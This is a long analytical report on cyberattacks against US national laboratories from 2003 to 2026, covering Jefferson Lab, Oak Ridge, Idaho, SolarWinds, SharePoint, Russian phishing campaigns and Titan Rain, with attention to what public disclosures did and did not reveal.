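The Pacific Northwest dates come from GCN, a trade magazine for government IT staff, which also reported that the laboratory had no estimated date for restoring remote services. Jefferson's staff did not have even limited web access until the day after GCN reported, on about 11 July, that the laboratory had restored its internet services the week before. Morris and Kowalski probably had reports like this in mind when they advised colleagues to bring up a web server as soon as possible. They noted that the press considers a site to be up if reporters can reach its website, while the department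 considers it up if the website and email are both working.

Staff continued to work on site throughout. They used the guest wireless network and portable media to get data, and the IT staff set up connections to banks for the business office.

### The accelerator and the physics clusters

Before the breach, Jefferson's accelerator network was inside the general laboratory network. Outside connections usually had to go through the general network first, and McGuckin admitted that this had encouraged his colleagues to rely on that network's managers for security. The arrangement offered little protection once intruders controlled the general network. McGuckin advised laboratories to "own your security policy" and to have active defenses on the accelerator network too.

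The new plan, described in Whitney (2011), *Network Status 7/7 ~4pm*, isolated the accelerator, the experimental halls and a free-electron laser from the rest of the site and from each other. Users would have to go through gateways that required two-factor authentication, meaning a password and a second proof of identity such as a smartcard. The plan also removed all users' administrator rights on desktop computers. One employee's extra rights had helped the malware spread at Oak Ridge in April.

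McGuckin's group also blocked the accelerator's control signals from reaching other networks by default. The experimental halls received them through separate read-only gateways, much as Hartman recommended after Oak Ridge's breach. The group moved all its Windows desktops from the accelerator network to their own network. Operators could still use office programs by opening a remote session from the accelerator network to a Windows desktop.

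The group first intended never to restore direct internet access to the accelerator's computers, but this "quickly proved untenable", McGuckin wrote. Developers could not work with colleagues elsewhere, and staff could not install security updates, which would have left the machines with known flaws that an intruder could exploit once inside. The group settled for an intermediate web server with a list of approved sites.

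The clusters that stayed partly accessible were for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates how quarks and gluons interact by treating space and time as a grid. In *Jefferson Lab Site Report*, Philpott (2009) expected their capacity to grow from 3 to 20 teraflop/s. Even 20 teraflop/s is less than a hundredth of the peak speed of Oak Ridge's Jaguar.

The clusters were working during the disconnection. In *Network Status 7/4-5*, Whitney told users to submit jobs by 5 pm on 5 July if they wanted them to run that night. The clusters stopped on 6 July, but *Network Status 7/6 ~10pm* attributes this to the thunderstorm. A progress review by Boroski (2012) puts uptime at 93.5% for Jefferson's part of a national lattice project in fiscal 2011, lower than at Brookhaven (97.9%) or Fermilab (96.7%). Jefferson's downtime was equivalent to about 24 days. Boroski does not give a cause, and the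 figure seems to leave out newer clusters that Jefferson bought with stimulus money, so it is weak evidence of the breach's effect.

Morris and Kowalski do not explain why they kept access open. They may have found no sign of intruders on the clusters, or decided that protecting basic physics calculations did not justify stopping them. They report in their slides that the breach did not affect safety or physical security systems.

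Pacific Northwest had a much larger machine. Johnson's responsibilities included a network that supported one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to VoiceAmerica's short profile *Jerry Johnson*. The report of his conference talk does not mention whether the intruders reached the supercomputer.

### Johnson's seven lessons

Johnson gave his audience seven lessons, which Dark Reading reported in full. He warned first about environments with several levels of security. The attackers had got through Pacific Northwest's well-protected perimeter, so he was putting more effort into protecting the data itself. He next advised removing old technologies that few people use. The compromised web server ran ColdFusion, Adobe's software for building websites, which the laboratory used very little. Administrators pay most attention to the software that most of the organisation depends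 on, and a flaw in a forgotten server can go unnoticed for years.

He also recommended monitoring for intruders around the clock. Jefferson's experience supports this advice, since the intruders took its data in the early morning. Morris and Kowalski asked other laboratories whether they needed help with monitoring outside working hours. Johnson wanted laboratories to keep their own forensic specialists, who can reconstruct an attack and assess the damage. Pacific Northwest's staff did this over the holiday weekend, and also rebuilt the domain controller and reinstalled the software on affected machines. The laboratory was unusually well prepared, because it already helped other agencies to analyse attacks. A smaller laboratory might find the same advice expensive to follow.

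Johnson's other three lessons were about managing the response. He advised putting a senior project manager on the team who could reach top management immediately. He told organisations to call for outside help without waiting, and he had warned his own public affairs office early so that it could prepare for reporters. He also advised staff to exchange mobile phone numbers and alternative email addresses before an attack, because Pacific Northwest's employees became hard to reach when it shut down its email and voicemail along with everything else.

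Jefferson avoided that problem because its email could run without the rest of the network. Morris and Kowalski listed stand-alone email among their lessons. Stand-alone email is probably the better solution where a laboratory can afford it, but the list of phone numbers costs almost nothing and still works if intruders have got into the email.

None of the seven deals directly with the shared domain controller. The first comes closest, but protecting data will not help much if the system that controls access to it accepts an intruder's login. Jefferson's lesson is more useful on that point.

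### Early public statements about stolen data

In the first week Greg Koller, Pacific Northwest's spokesman, said no classified information had been compromised and the laboratory had found no indication "at this time" that data had been taken from its unclassified networks. Reuters reported this in an article that International Business Times carried as *Government facilities targets of cyber attacks*. Koller gave GCN much the same answer ten days after the attack. Dark Reading's July article has a stronger version, in which the laboratory said the intruders had accessed no classified or sensitive information.

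Koller's wording is easier to defend because staff were still removing malicious code and could report only what they had found so far. Some of the intruders had also been exploring the network for weeks, so a flat denial of access was hard to support that early. Johnson, as reported, neither confirmed nor withdrew the assurance in the September talk.

Jefferson's spokesman, Dean Golembeski, made no similar claim about stolen data. In Route Fifty's *Energy lab restoring website, investigating attack*, he said only that an unidentified party had carried out a cyberattack and that the laboratory held no classified information. He was right about classified information, but the laboratory did have sensitive material. McGuckin planned complete segmentation at its free-electron laser because some of the work there was sensitive, and a later notice from Jefferson Lab (2011) announced new security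 controls for staff who handled sensitive information.

Six months later, Morris and Kowalski reported that data had left Jefferson before the laboratory disconnected, which was before Golembeski spoke to the press. He may not have known, since staff had only an initial understanding of the attack by 2 July. In their slides, Morris and Kowalski identify the intruders' goal as "science, engineering and technology information" but do not say how much data the intruders took or what it contained.

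## What the notices to victims and staff say about the 2007 phishing campaign

Oak Ridge had already lost data to phishing in the autumn of 2007, three and a half years before the breach that took it offline. The 2007 intruders probably took personal details of people who had visited the laboratory, so its managers had to inform outsiders as well as staff. They sent about 12,000 letters and posted a public notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Potential Identity Theft*, which covers what visitors needed to know to protect themselves. Thom Mason, who was already director, wrote to employees on 3 December in a memo that reporters quoted at length. He gave the numbers of emails and victims and urged staff to be more careful with attachments.

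### The emails

The first email arrived on 29 October 2007, and at least six more waves followed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lab visitor info may have been accessed*. Each email looked official and asked the reader to open an attachment or follow a link. Waterman's *U.S. labs under cyberattack* (2007) reported that one was about a scientific conference supposedly organised by the Department of Defense. Others imitated complaints filed with the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. When an employee opened the attachment or link, the intruder planted a program on the employee's computer that could copy and send out information.

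Mason counted about 1,100 "attempts to steal data" and believed that about 11 staff had opened an attachment. Markoff (2007) wrote in *China Link Suspected in Lab Hacking* that the emails went to roughly 1,100 employees, about a quarter of the workforce, but the Philadelphia Inquirer reported 1,100 messages, which fits Mason's word "attempts" better.

The figures don't establish that Oak Ridge's staff were much more careful in 2007 than in 2011, when about 11% of recipients clicked. Eleven openings from 1,100 messages is only 1%, but if the intruders sent all seven emails to the same people, there were about 157 recipients, and 7% of them opened one.

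Two of the lures had themes that ordinary criminals were using in the same week. On 29 October, the day the first phishing email reached Oak Ridge, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned the public about a fake complaint email with a virus attached (Claburn, *Spam Spoofs FTC E-Mail To Distribute Keylogger*, 2007). Emails posing as messages from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission were also circulating, according to PLANSPONSOR's *That Complaint from the FTC?* (2007).

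The laboratory's intruders may have copied a scam that was already working elsewhere, or investigators may have counted some of the scam's own emails among the campaign's 1,100. Copying is somewhat more likely, because the email that the FTC described had spelling and grammar mistakes, whereas Mason wrote that all seven of Oak Ridge's looked legitimate at first glance.

US-CERT's *Federal Trade Commission Reports Spoofed Email* (2007) explains that the public scam worked by persuading people to run the attachment rather than by exploiting a software flaw, so no update could protect against it. If Oak Ridge's emails worked the same way, prompt patching would not have helped, though it can help against an attack through a known browser flaw.

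*Phishing Attack Hits National Labs* (Vaas, 2007) reports that Mason also told staff that "every security system at ORNL was in place and in compliance". Earlier that year, however, the department's Inspector General had criticised the laboratory for doing too little to protect employees' personal information. One complaint, according to *Cyber hackers infiltrate ORNL* (Munger, 2007), was that it had been slow to encrypt mobile devices. Encrypting a laptop protects its files if someone steals the machine. But a program running on an employee's unlocked computer can usually read whatever the employee can, so the laboratory could have lost the visitor data even if it had fixed everything on the auditors' list.

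### The visitor database

The database held names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers for people who visited between 1990 and 2004. A Social Security number and date of birth can be enough for a thief to open a credit account. Visitors had to supply these details to get permission to enter. Munger (2007) reports in *Cyber hackers hit ORNL; thousands potentially affected* that they included scientists, university officials, business people and journalists, but not young students on tours.

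The laboratory may have sent the 12,000 letters only to people for whom it had a usable address, though news reports often treated that number as a count of potential victims. An unknown number of others may have had to rely on the website or the news. The laboratory was hosting about 3,000 guest researchers a year by 2007. At that rate, 15 years of records would cover 45,000 stays, though many researchers must have come more than once and the rate may have been lower in the 1990s. Managers also warned that some addresses were out of date.

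The laboratory had sent the letters by 6 December, 38 days after the first email. It advised visitors to place a fraud alert on their credit files, which asks lenders to contact them before opening a new account, and to keep checking their credit reports. It also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the stolen information. That was only mildly reassuring, because people keep the same birth date and usually the same Social Security number for life, so a thief could still use them years later.

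The newest records were about three years old and the oldest about 17. Neither the notice nor the published parts of the memo explain why the laboratory still needed the Social Security number of someone who had visited in 1990. Deleting the old numbers would have protected those visitors even if an employee opened a malicious attachment.

### Why a spy might want the list

Identity theft seemed an odd reason to attack a national laboratory. Munger (2007) pointed out in a newspaper column, *DOE incinerator down as waste concerns go up*, that thieves could surely find personal data in easier places. Billy Stair, the laboratory's spokesman, refused to discuss motives because "ultimately we can only speculate".

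Mark Rasch, a former head of cybercrime at the Justice Department, told Waterman that the database might have been "a target of opportunity", which the intruders took because they had found it. But he added that a foreign intelligence service might want the visitors' names as leads to people with access to secrets. Such a service could look for the same names at other laboratories, or write to the visitors with a convincing reference to Oak Ridge.

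Rasch is the only named person in the contemporary coverage to suggest this motive, and he was speculating from outside the investigation. The list would have been a crude way to find people who knew secrets, since many visitors came for open science. It would be more useful if it included each visitor's employer, host and visit dates, but the notice mentions only "other personal information such as" Social Security numbers and birth dates. The database could plausibly have been useful to a spy, but no evidence shows that the intruders came for it.

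### Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Livermore

Mason described the attack as part of a coordinated attempt on numerous laboratories and other institutions. He did not name them, but two weapons laboratories also reported attacks in the same weeks. The table combines the laboratories' statements from ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs* (2007), Nextgov's *National labs suffer cybersecurity breaches* (2007) and the reports above.

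| Laboratory | Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | About 1,100 emails from 29 October; about 11 staff opened one | Probably the visitor database |
| Los Alamos | Intrusion on the unclassified yellow network; staff told on 9 November | "A significant amount of data" |
| Livermore | About 1,000 emails with attachments in October and November | None reported |

Livermore is unlikely to have escaped by luck. If all 1,000 of its emails had reached staff, and each had the same 1% chance of being opened as at Oak Ridge, the chance that nobody opened any would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For even a 50% chance of escaping, Livermore would have had to stop all but about 69 of them. This calculation supports the statement by its spokesman, Steve Wampler, that its security systems identified and removed the emails.

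However, the calculation holds only if the two labs' emails were equally convincing. Wampler called Livermore's "spam-type", so some may have been crude mass mailings that most filters would catch. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because Oak Ridge counted emails that entered its network and Livermore counted emails that it removed. Nobody published how many Oak Ridge had blocked, or whether any had slipped past Livermore's filters unnoticed. Livermore's filters evidently worked on the emails it received, but they might not have stopped Oak Ridge's.

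Los Alamos is harder to compare because its spokesmen did not explain how the intruders got in. One of them, Kevin Roark, declined to say whether the attack was connected to the one on Oak Ridge. He told Waterman that the intruders had compromised "a very small number, single figures" of unclassified computers. The small number does not limit the possible loss much, because one office computer can often open shared drives that hold far more data than its own disk.

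The yellow network held personnel records, companies' confidential information and material on naval reactors, according to Physics Today's *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs*. The "significant amount" of data taken from it could therefore include anything from staff lists to reactor documents. The laboratory said only that forensic investigators were examining what had been taken.

Los Alamos also wrote to its staff. An anonymous comment on *US Military 'Hacked' by Emails* (2007), a discussion page on the technology news site Slashdot, reproduces what looks like the start of a memo from the lab's director, Michael Anastasio. The text has the right date, 9 November, and its heading describes the event as a reminder to be "cyber security aware". Nobody has verified the text, and it breaks off before any details of the attack.

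Ten months later, at a hearing in September 2008, members of Congress were still publicly asking what had been lost. About 13,000 people used the yellow network by then, and GAO, Congress's auditor, had reported security lapses on it in *Information Security*. John Shimkus, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether any attempts on the network had succeeded and what the laboratory had lost. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Continuing Security Concerns at DOE's National Laboratories* (2010) records his questions. He may have known more from private briefings.

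*Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio* (2008), for the same hearing, calls the network the backbone of the laboratory's operations and reports that staff were building a separate network for foreign employees. Its opening summary names cyber threats as Anastasio's greatest concern but does not mention the 2007 theft.

### Addresses in China

On 5 December the Department of Homeland Security sent security officials in government and industry a confidential memo written by US-CERT. It listed internet addresses linked to locations in China, and government officials said it was related to the October attack on Oak Ridge. Markoff obtained a copy for the New York Times from a company executive. FBI and Homeland Security officials told ABC News that they believed the attacks came from China, but investigators could not tell whether a government or a private group was responsible.

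A Homeland Security official was more cautious about an advisory that US-CERT had issued in November, which may or may not be the same document. The advisory listed 12 "signatures", such as an address to which malicious software was sending stolen passwords. The official told Waterman that it had no information about who the attackers were, and that similar methods did not mean the attacks were linked. US-CERT did not publish its warning about these attacks. Its *Monthly Activity Summary* for November 2007 covers emails that falsely appeared to come from government agencies but does not mention the laboratories.

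The internet address in a victim's logs identifies only the last computer an intruder worked through, which is often a stranger's computer that the intruder has taken over. China had one of the world's highest proportions of infected personal computers in 2007, so intruders anywhere could conveniently hide their location by working through computers there.

If intruders based in China left Chinese addresses nine times in ten, and intruders elsewhere did so three times in ten, an investigator who started with even odds and found Chinese addresses would be only 75% sure that the intruders were in China (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). These rates are invented, but any realistic pair would leave some doubt, and the addresses alone would not show whether the intruders worked for the state. Officials may have had better evidence that they did not publish. Investigators usually attribute an attack by combining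 addresses with other traces, such as reused software and working hours.

### What a notice to victims leaves out

A notice to victims is good evidence for what it admits, because an organisation has little reason to invent an embarrassing loss. Oak Ridge's notice is a little firmer than the memo from its director, Mason. He wrote that the hackers had "potentially succeeded" in reaching the database, while the laboratory told visitors it had "reason to believe that data was stolen" from the database.

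The notice doesn't explain how the intruders got from the infected office computers to the visitor database. One of the 11 employees may have had access to the database. The intruders could also have stolen a password and moved through several machines. Access controls on the database would matter most in the first case, and network segmentation in the second.

The notice also omits the dates when staff detected the intrusion and when the data was taken. It gives only the date of the first email, so the exact dwell time is unknown. Staff must have detected the intrusion by 3 December, when Mason wrote his memo, so the dwell time for that first wave was at most 35 days. It could have been much shorter, since managers may have known for weeks before they told everyone.

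The notice to visitors covers little beyond their own data. It says that no classified information was lost, but does not say whether the intruders also took research files, emails or passwords. Mason warned staff that reconstructing the event would probably take weeks or longer, and that he could not discuss further details for some time.

Stair did rule out access to the Jaguar supercomputer, telling reporters on 6 December that "there was no access at all". Some people had assumed that intruders who reached the database could also reach Jaguar. Mason had warned three days earlier about how long the reconstruction would take, and the coverage does not explain how investigators had already ruled out access to Jaguar.

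## What laboratories have disclosed about breaches since 2020

Most public accounts of breaches since 2020 are much less detailed than the timeline Jefferson's staff presented in 2012. They usually consist of a few sentences from a spokesperson, often speaking for the whole department. Idaho is the exception, as it posted a long notice about stolen personnel records and its head of cybersecurity gave a frank talk about a different break-in.

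Several of the newer cases began with a supplier, whose software or service the laboratory had already decided to trust.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells software for monitoring and managing networks. Intruders broke into the company and hid malicious code in an update, which thousands of customers installed. The attack did not require anyone at those organisations to open a deceptive email, and installing updates promptly increased the risk. Network-management software is a good starting point for intruders because it connects to machines throughout an organisation and often stores administrators' passwords.

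*US nuclear weapons agency breached amid massive cyberattack* (Bertrand, 2020) reports that in December 2020 officials found suspicious activity on networks at Sandia and Los Alamos, the office that transports nuclear materials, a field office in Richland, Washington, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Bertrand's unnamed sources said the intruders had done the most damage at the commission. They also said the Department of Energy did not yet know whether the intruders had accessed anything, and that establishing the full extent of the breach might take weeks.

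The next day, department spokeswoman Shaylyn Hynes said in the US Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that investigators had so far found the malware "isolated to business networks only". She said it had not affected the department's essential national security functions, including NNSA's, and that staff had disconnected all the vulnerable software. Spokespeople for Los Alamos, Sandia and NNSA referred reporters to her statement, according to E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*, so neither laboratory described its own case. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2020) that the affected systems were unclassified.

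Hynes's statement is more direct than most about how far the intruders got, but it covers only the malware. Once inside, an intruder can log in to other machines with stolen passwords and leave no malware on them. However, the intruders never used their access at most of the organisations that installed the update, so the laboratories may have had the malware and lost nothing.

Hynes did not define "business networks". Los Alamos had five research clusters on its yellow network in 2011, and if the layout was still similar in 2020, malware confined to that network could have been close to supercomputers. Hynes's statement is fairly good evidence that investigators had found no malware on classified systems by 18 December, but weak evidence about unclassified research systems.

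### SharePoint, 2025

In July 2025, intruders used a zero-day flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into copies that organisations ran on their own servers. The flaw let them read files and run programs remotely. Microsoft found three China-based groups exploiting it as early as 7 July, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025).

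The Department of Energy's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, confirmed that the Microsoft SharePoint attack began to affect the department, including NNSA, on Friday 18 July 2025 (Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025)). That was 11 days after the earliest attacks Microsoft knew of. He did not explain how staff established the date, so it could be when the intruders entered or when somebody noticed them.

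The Department of Energy said that the Microsoft SharePoint hack affected very few of its systems, and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaw. An unnamed source said that the National Nuclear Security Administration was not known to have lost sensitive or classified information, but that the intruders had also compromised other parts of the department. Both statements come from a Bloomberg report excerpted in beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*.

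A week later the department confirmed an attack on Fermilab, its particle physics laboratory near Chicago. A spokesperson said that attackers "did attempt to access" the laboratory's SharePoint servers, but that staff quickly identified them and the impact was minimal, with no sensitive or classified data accessed (Insurance Journal (2025)). The servers were back online by then.

The word "attempt" suggests that the attackers failed, but the statement also mentions an impact and servers being brought back online. Staff may have switched the servers off as a precaution, or the attackers may have got in and found little. The spokesperson would not give more details. The assurance about classified data is less reassuring at Fermilab than it would be at Livermore, because particle physicists publish most of their work.

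The campaign hit more than 400 organisations worldwide, so the intruders may have broken into any vulnerable server they found rather than targeting the laboratories. Microsoft blamed two groups sponsored by the Chinese government for some of the attacks. China's embassy replied that it opposed all cyberattacks and objected to accusations without solid evidence.

### Idaho's personnel records, 2023

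The Department of Energy benefited from using the cloud in 2025, but two years earlier Idaho National Laboratory had lost data from Oracle HCM, a cloud service it used for payroll and benefits. Early on 20 November 2023, the laboratory's managers learned that somebody had stolen records from the service's test environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The thief posted the data online, according to the laboratory's *Data Breach Information*.

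Idaho National Laboratory told state regulators that a data theft affected 45,047 people (The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab*). That was roughly eight times its staff of about 5,700.

| Group | Data taken |
|---|---|
| Staff employed on 1 June 2023 | Several kinds of sensitive data, which could include Social Security numbers, salaries and bank details |
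| Their spouses and dependants | Names and dates of birth, among other data |
| Staff who had left or retired earlier | Names and dates of birth, and more for many of them |
| Cleanup contractor's staff from 2005 to mid-2006 | Possibly included |
| Staff who joined after 1 June 2023 | None |

The cut-off date suggests that somebody copied the live records into the test environment on 1 June. Real records make tests more realistic, but invented ones are enough for most purposes and would be worthless to a thief. The laboratory did not say why it had used real data, how the intruder got in, or which subcontractor was supporting the system.

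The cleanup staff had worked for a separate contractor, which had used the laboratory's personnel system for a while. When the laboratory moved to Oracle, it loaded their records as those of former employees. The breach therefore exposed data about jobs that some of them had left 17 years before. The records were in a test system, where an employer has few reasons to put old payroll data.

SiegedSec, a group that describes its attacks as political, claimed responsibility. Some of its earlier claims had been false, but The Record checked screenshots of the data and confirmed that the people listed worked at the laboratory. The hackers also claimed to have "hundreds of thousands" of data points, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Lab Suffers Major Data Breach*. That is compatible with the official figure of 45,047 people, since five details on each would come to about 225,000.

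By 7 February 2024, several employees had received letters at home that contained their personal information and demanded money under threat. The senders may not have been the original hackers, because anyone could have used the data once it was online.

On the first day, the laboratory's spokeswoman said the breach had affected "the servers supporting its Oracle HCM system", which could have meant machines on site. The later notice stated that the laboratory's own network was not breached. This is believable, because the thief could have taken everything he posted from the outside service. The laboratory's firewalls and segmentation therefore had no effect on the outcome. The theft did not directly bring anyone closer to the research systems, though managers warned staff to expect phishing that used the stolen details.

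### Cold River's false login pages, 2022

In August and September 2022, the Russian hacking group Cold River created fake login pages for Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore and emailed nuclear scientists to try to get their passwords. Reuters identified the campaign from internet records, and five outside experts confirmed the group's involvement (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2023). Reuters could not determine whether any attempt had worked. Brookhaven declined to comment, Livermore did not reply, and Argonne referred the question to the Department of Energy, which also declined.

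The chairmen of two House committees, James Comer and Frank Lucas, then asked the department for documents. They wrote that it was "unclear whether the attempted intrusions were successful", according to the House Science Committee. Their request covered the period from 1 July 2022, with a deadline of 16 February 2023, according to FedTech's *House Committees’ Inquiry into National Labs Spotlights the Threat of Spear-Phishing* (2023). An NNSA spokesperson told the magazine there was no evidence that NNSA's networks or information systems had been affected. That statement covered Livermore but not Brookhaven or Argonne, which belong to the Office of Science.

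Ten months later, prosecutors described a success. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), a grand jury charged two alleged members of the group, which prosecutors call Callisto. The following details are allegations:

1. On 30 May 2022, the intruders set up an email account in the name of a State Department employee and used it to write to a nuclear engineer at one of the department's facilities.
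2. Days later, the engineer clicked on the link and entered the username and password for a work email account.
3. The intruders logged in and added a rule that moved every message from the IT department to the deleted items folder, so that the engineer would not see warnings about the logins.
4. In August, they wrote to the engineer's colleagues from six more false accounts. One imitated the engineer's personal email address.

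Prosecutors did not name the facility, but they counted it among the department's "17 facilities". The department has 17 national laboratories, so the facility was very probably one of them, though it might not have been one of the three that Reuters named. The committees' request also began a month too late to cover the original email or any record the facility made of it in June.

The group also impersonated employees of other facilities. In late September, two people at one facility received an email that mentioned an attachment but had none. One of them wrote back to ask for it, and the group sent a PDF with a link to a page designed to steal passwords. The trick leads victims to request the dangerous file, so they expect it when it arrives. Prosecutors do not allege that this person gave up a password.

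They also did not specify what the intruders took from the engineer's mailbox or when the intruders lost access. The indictment does not allege that the intruders used the mailbox to reach any other system at the facility. A mailbox can still hold drafts, travel plans and contacts, which intruders can use to write more convincing emails to colleagues.

Defenders have a good chance of catching this kind of intruder by watching for the inbox rule. Few employees have any reason to delete every message from the IT department unread, so an alarm on such rules would rarely be false, like Pacific Northwest's alarm on new privileges. Staff would have to warn the employee by phone or text message, since the intruder controls the email.

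### Email theft without a click, 2025–26

Laundry Bear, another Russian group, found a way to steal email without a password or a click. It targeted Zimbra, which lets people read their email in a web browser. Viewing a malicious message in a vulnerable version of Zimbra ran the group's code, according to a warning that the NSA and allied agencies published on 23 July 2026 (NSA, 2026). The campaign had begun a year earlier with a zero-day. Previewing the message could also be enough, and the group had compromised more than ten Western organisations, according to *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

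Lyngaas reports in *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails* that one viewing could give the group three months of a person's email and the organisation's entire address directory. The directory, like Oak Ridge's project list in 2011, could help an intruder choose the next targets.

Training staff to be suspicious of links does nothing against this method. If half of recipients view a message, an intruder who sends it to ten people with a vulnerable system has a 99.9% chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Updating the email software helps once a fix exists, but until then laboratories can only monitor the software for malicious activity. The agencies advised both measures in the IC3 copy of their warning.

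The link to the laboratories is uncertain. Proofpoint, an email security company, identified the group in September 2025 and listed US nuclear installations among the group's targets, according to ASIS International. Greg Lesnewich, a Proofpoint researcher, told CNN that the hackers were targeting people and organisations with an interest in nuclear fusion, probably to see how far Russia's competitors had got. The agencies' list of targets was broader and included the energy and education sectors.

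Neither Proofpoint nor the agencies named a laboratory, and the department did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Fusion researchers also work at universities and private companies, and a "nuclear installation" may be a power station. The campaign is good evidence that Russian intruders wanted the kind of knowledge the laboratories have, but not that they got it from a laboratory.

### Idaho's internet-facing servers

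The other break-in at Idaho National Laboratory came through its DMZ. Robert Roser, the laboratory's head of cybersecurity, described it in 2026, according to FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026). MeriTalk dated the break-in to 2020, while FedTech reported only that it happened shortly after Roser joined the laboratory. FedTech also reported that it was eventually attributed to APT41, a skilled group linked to China, but did not say who attributed it or on what evidence.

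Roser learned of the breach from a phone call at about two in the morning. The investigation found that the laboratory had no inventory of the applications in its DMZ and no change control, which would have required somebody to approve a new application before it went live. A developer had put an application there that used an open-source web-forms library with a known vulnerability. Without an inventory, Idaho's administrators could not look up which machines were affected when such a flaw became public.

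The application also still had its default credentials, the username and password that come with a product and that anyone can look up. "They just walked right in," Roser said. If he meant that the intruders logged in with the default password, fixing the library would not have kept them out.

The laboratory's security tools detected the intruders, but the laboratory had disabled some of the tools' functions because users complained that they slowed things down. Users notice a slow computer every day, while an automatic block may help only once in several years. The tools "weren't allowed to react," Roser said, so a person had to read the alerts and act on them.

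Staff realised within 24 hours that intruders were active, and took the whole DMZ off the internet in about 36 hours. If both times run from the moment of entry, the intruders had another 12 hours after staff discovered them, long enough to copy about 5.4 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection. If the 36 hours began at the discovery, the intruders could have had up to 60 hours. A tool with permission to block the connection might have done so in seconds.

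Even so, this was quick compared with the 37 days Jefferson's staff took to detect their intruders in 2011. Idaho's staff also seem to have needed to disconnect only the DMZ.

Roser, as reported, did not discuss whether the intruders got past the DMZ or what they took. He spoke at a summit held by the security company Zscaler, whose products Idaho had bought after the break-in. His description of the failures is credible despite the setting, because it embarrasses the laboratory. His choice of remedy needs more caution. An inventory, a changed password and tools that were allowed to act would have dealt with the failures he listed without a new network design.

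### Idaho's move to zero trust

In the new design, known as zero trust, access depends on who the user is and which application they want, not on where they are in the network.

Under the older arrangement, an employee at home connects through a VPN, and her laptop can then try to contact any machine that the internal firewalls allow, as if it were in the office. An intruder with her login can do the same and look for more valuable targets.

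Under zero trust, an employee requests one application, such as the travel claims system. A service checks her identity and whether her job entitles her to use the application, then connects her only to that application. An intruder with her login can file a false travel claim but cannot search the network for a domain controller, because he is never on the network.

Roser wanted to stop using VPNs. The laboratory adopted two Zscaler services, one for staff access to the internet and one for access to its internal applications, and began to tie permissions more closely to people's roles. It also made its security tools harder to override, which addresses the 2020 failure more directly. Staff have built a cluster of graphics processors and are testing machine learning on it to spot suspicious activity.

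Zero trust also requires a laboratory to inventory its applications, because administrators cannot grant access to an application they have not listed. Nobody could have reached an unlisted application like the one in Idaho's DMZ, provided that developers could no longer connect applications to the internet themselves. But an application meant for the public must stay open to strangers, and it still needs updates and a proper password.

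The design makes the identity system even more important. Anyone who controls it can grant himself access to any application, so losing it would be as dangerous as losing the domain controllers that intruders captured at Jefferson and Pacific Northwest. A stolen login still works for everything its owner may use, and the engineer whom Cold River targeted would have given up a mailbox under either arrangement. The laboratory's staff now reach their applications through Zscaler, so an intruder who compromised the company might gain the kind of access that the SolarWinds compromise gave intruders in 2020.

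Roser's examples were about staff and their applications. FedTech did not report whether Idaho had extended the design to its supercomputers, where researchers log in to shared machines and can run almost any program.

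## What tracking and prosecuting the intruders showed

A breached organisation usually sees only its own part of a campaign. Investigators who follow the intruders back to the machines they work from may find other victims, and sometimes the stolen files. In the cases below, an analyst at Sandia traced intruders to southern China, a security company read the logs of a server that controlled infected machines, and the FBI caught a former federal employee in a sting.

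### Titan Rain

Shawn Carpenter's job at Sandia was to detect intrusions into the laboratory's networks. In September 2003 he helped investigate a break-in at Lockheed Martin, the aerospace company whose subsidiary ran Sandia. A strikingly similar attack hit Sandia several months later, according to an August 2005 Time magazine article about him. After comparing notes with an Army cyberintelligence analyst, Carpenter suspected that one group was attacking military bases and contractors across the country. Federal investigators gave the group the code name Titan Rain.

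Carpenter said a whole attack took the intruders 10 to 30 minutes. They took over a hidden section of a hard drive, compressed as many files as they could and sent them to machines in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and from there to mainland China. Then they erased their traces and left a small program that would let them back in. They seem to have copied in bulk and sorted later, which would explain the speed. Watching such a group for four days, as Oak Ridge's staff did with their intruders in 2011, would be very risky.

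In late May 2004 he found a large cache of stolen documents on a server in South Korea. He explained in Computerwoche's *Reverse hacker describes ordeal* that it held US military information and hundreds of pages about NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which were marked as export-controlled and the property of Lockheed Martin. He eventually followed the trail to three routers in Guangdong, China, that connected a local network to the internet.

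He installed a program on the main router that emailed him whenever the intruders made a connection. Within two weeks he had almost 23,000 messages, or about 68 an hour. He estimated that each router had six to ten workstations behind it, staffed around the clock.

Sandia could not have learned the scale of the intrusions from its own logs. Time also obtained documents listing break-ins at NASA, the World Bank and Redstone Arsenal, an Army base. Carpenter found files from Redstone, including flight-planning software that the Army and Air Force used. None of the files known to have been stolen were classified, but many fell under export-control laws.

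### What left Sandia, and when

No public account identifies anything that the Titan Rain intruders took from Sandia. The orbiter documents belonged to Lockheed Martin, and Carpenter described them as his first evidence that intruders had compromised organisations other than Sandia. He had recovered stolen Sandia password files in earlier investigations, but he did not connect those thefts to Titan Rain.

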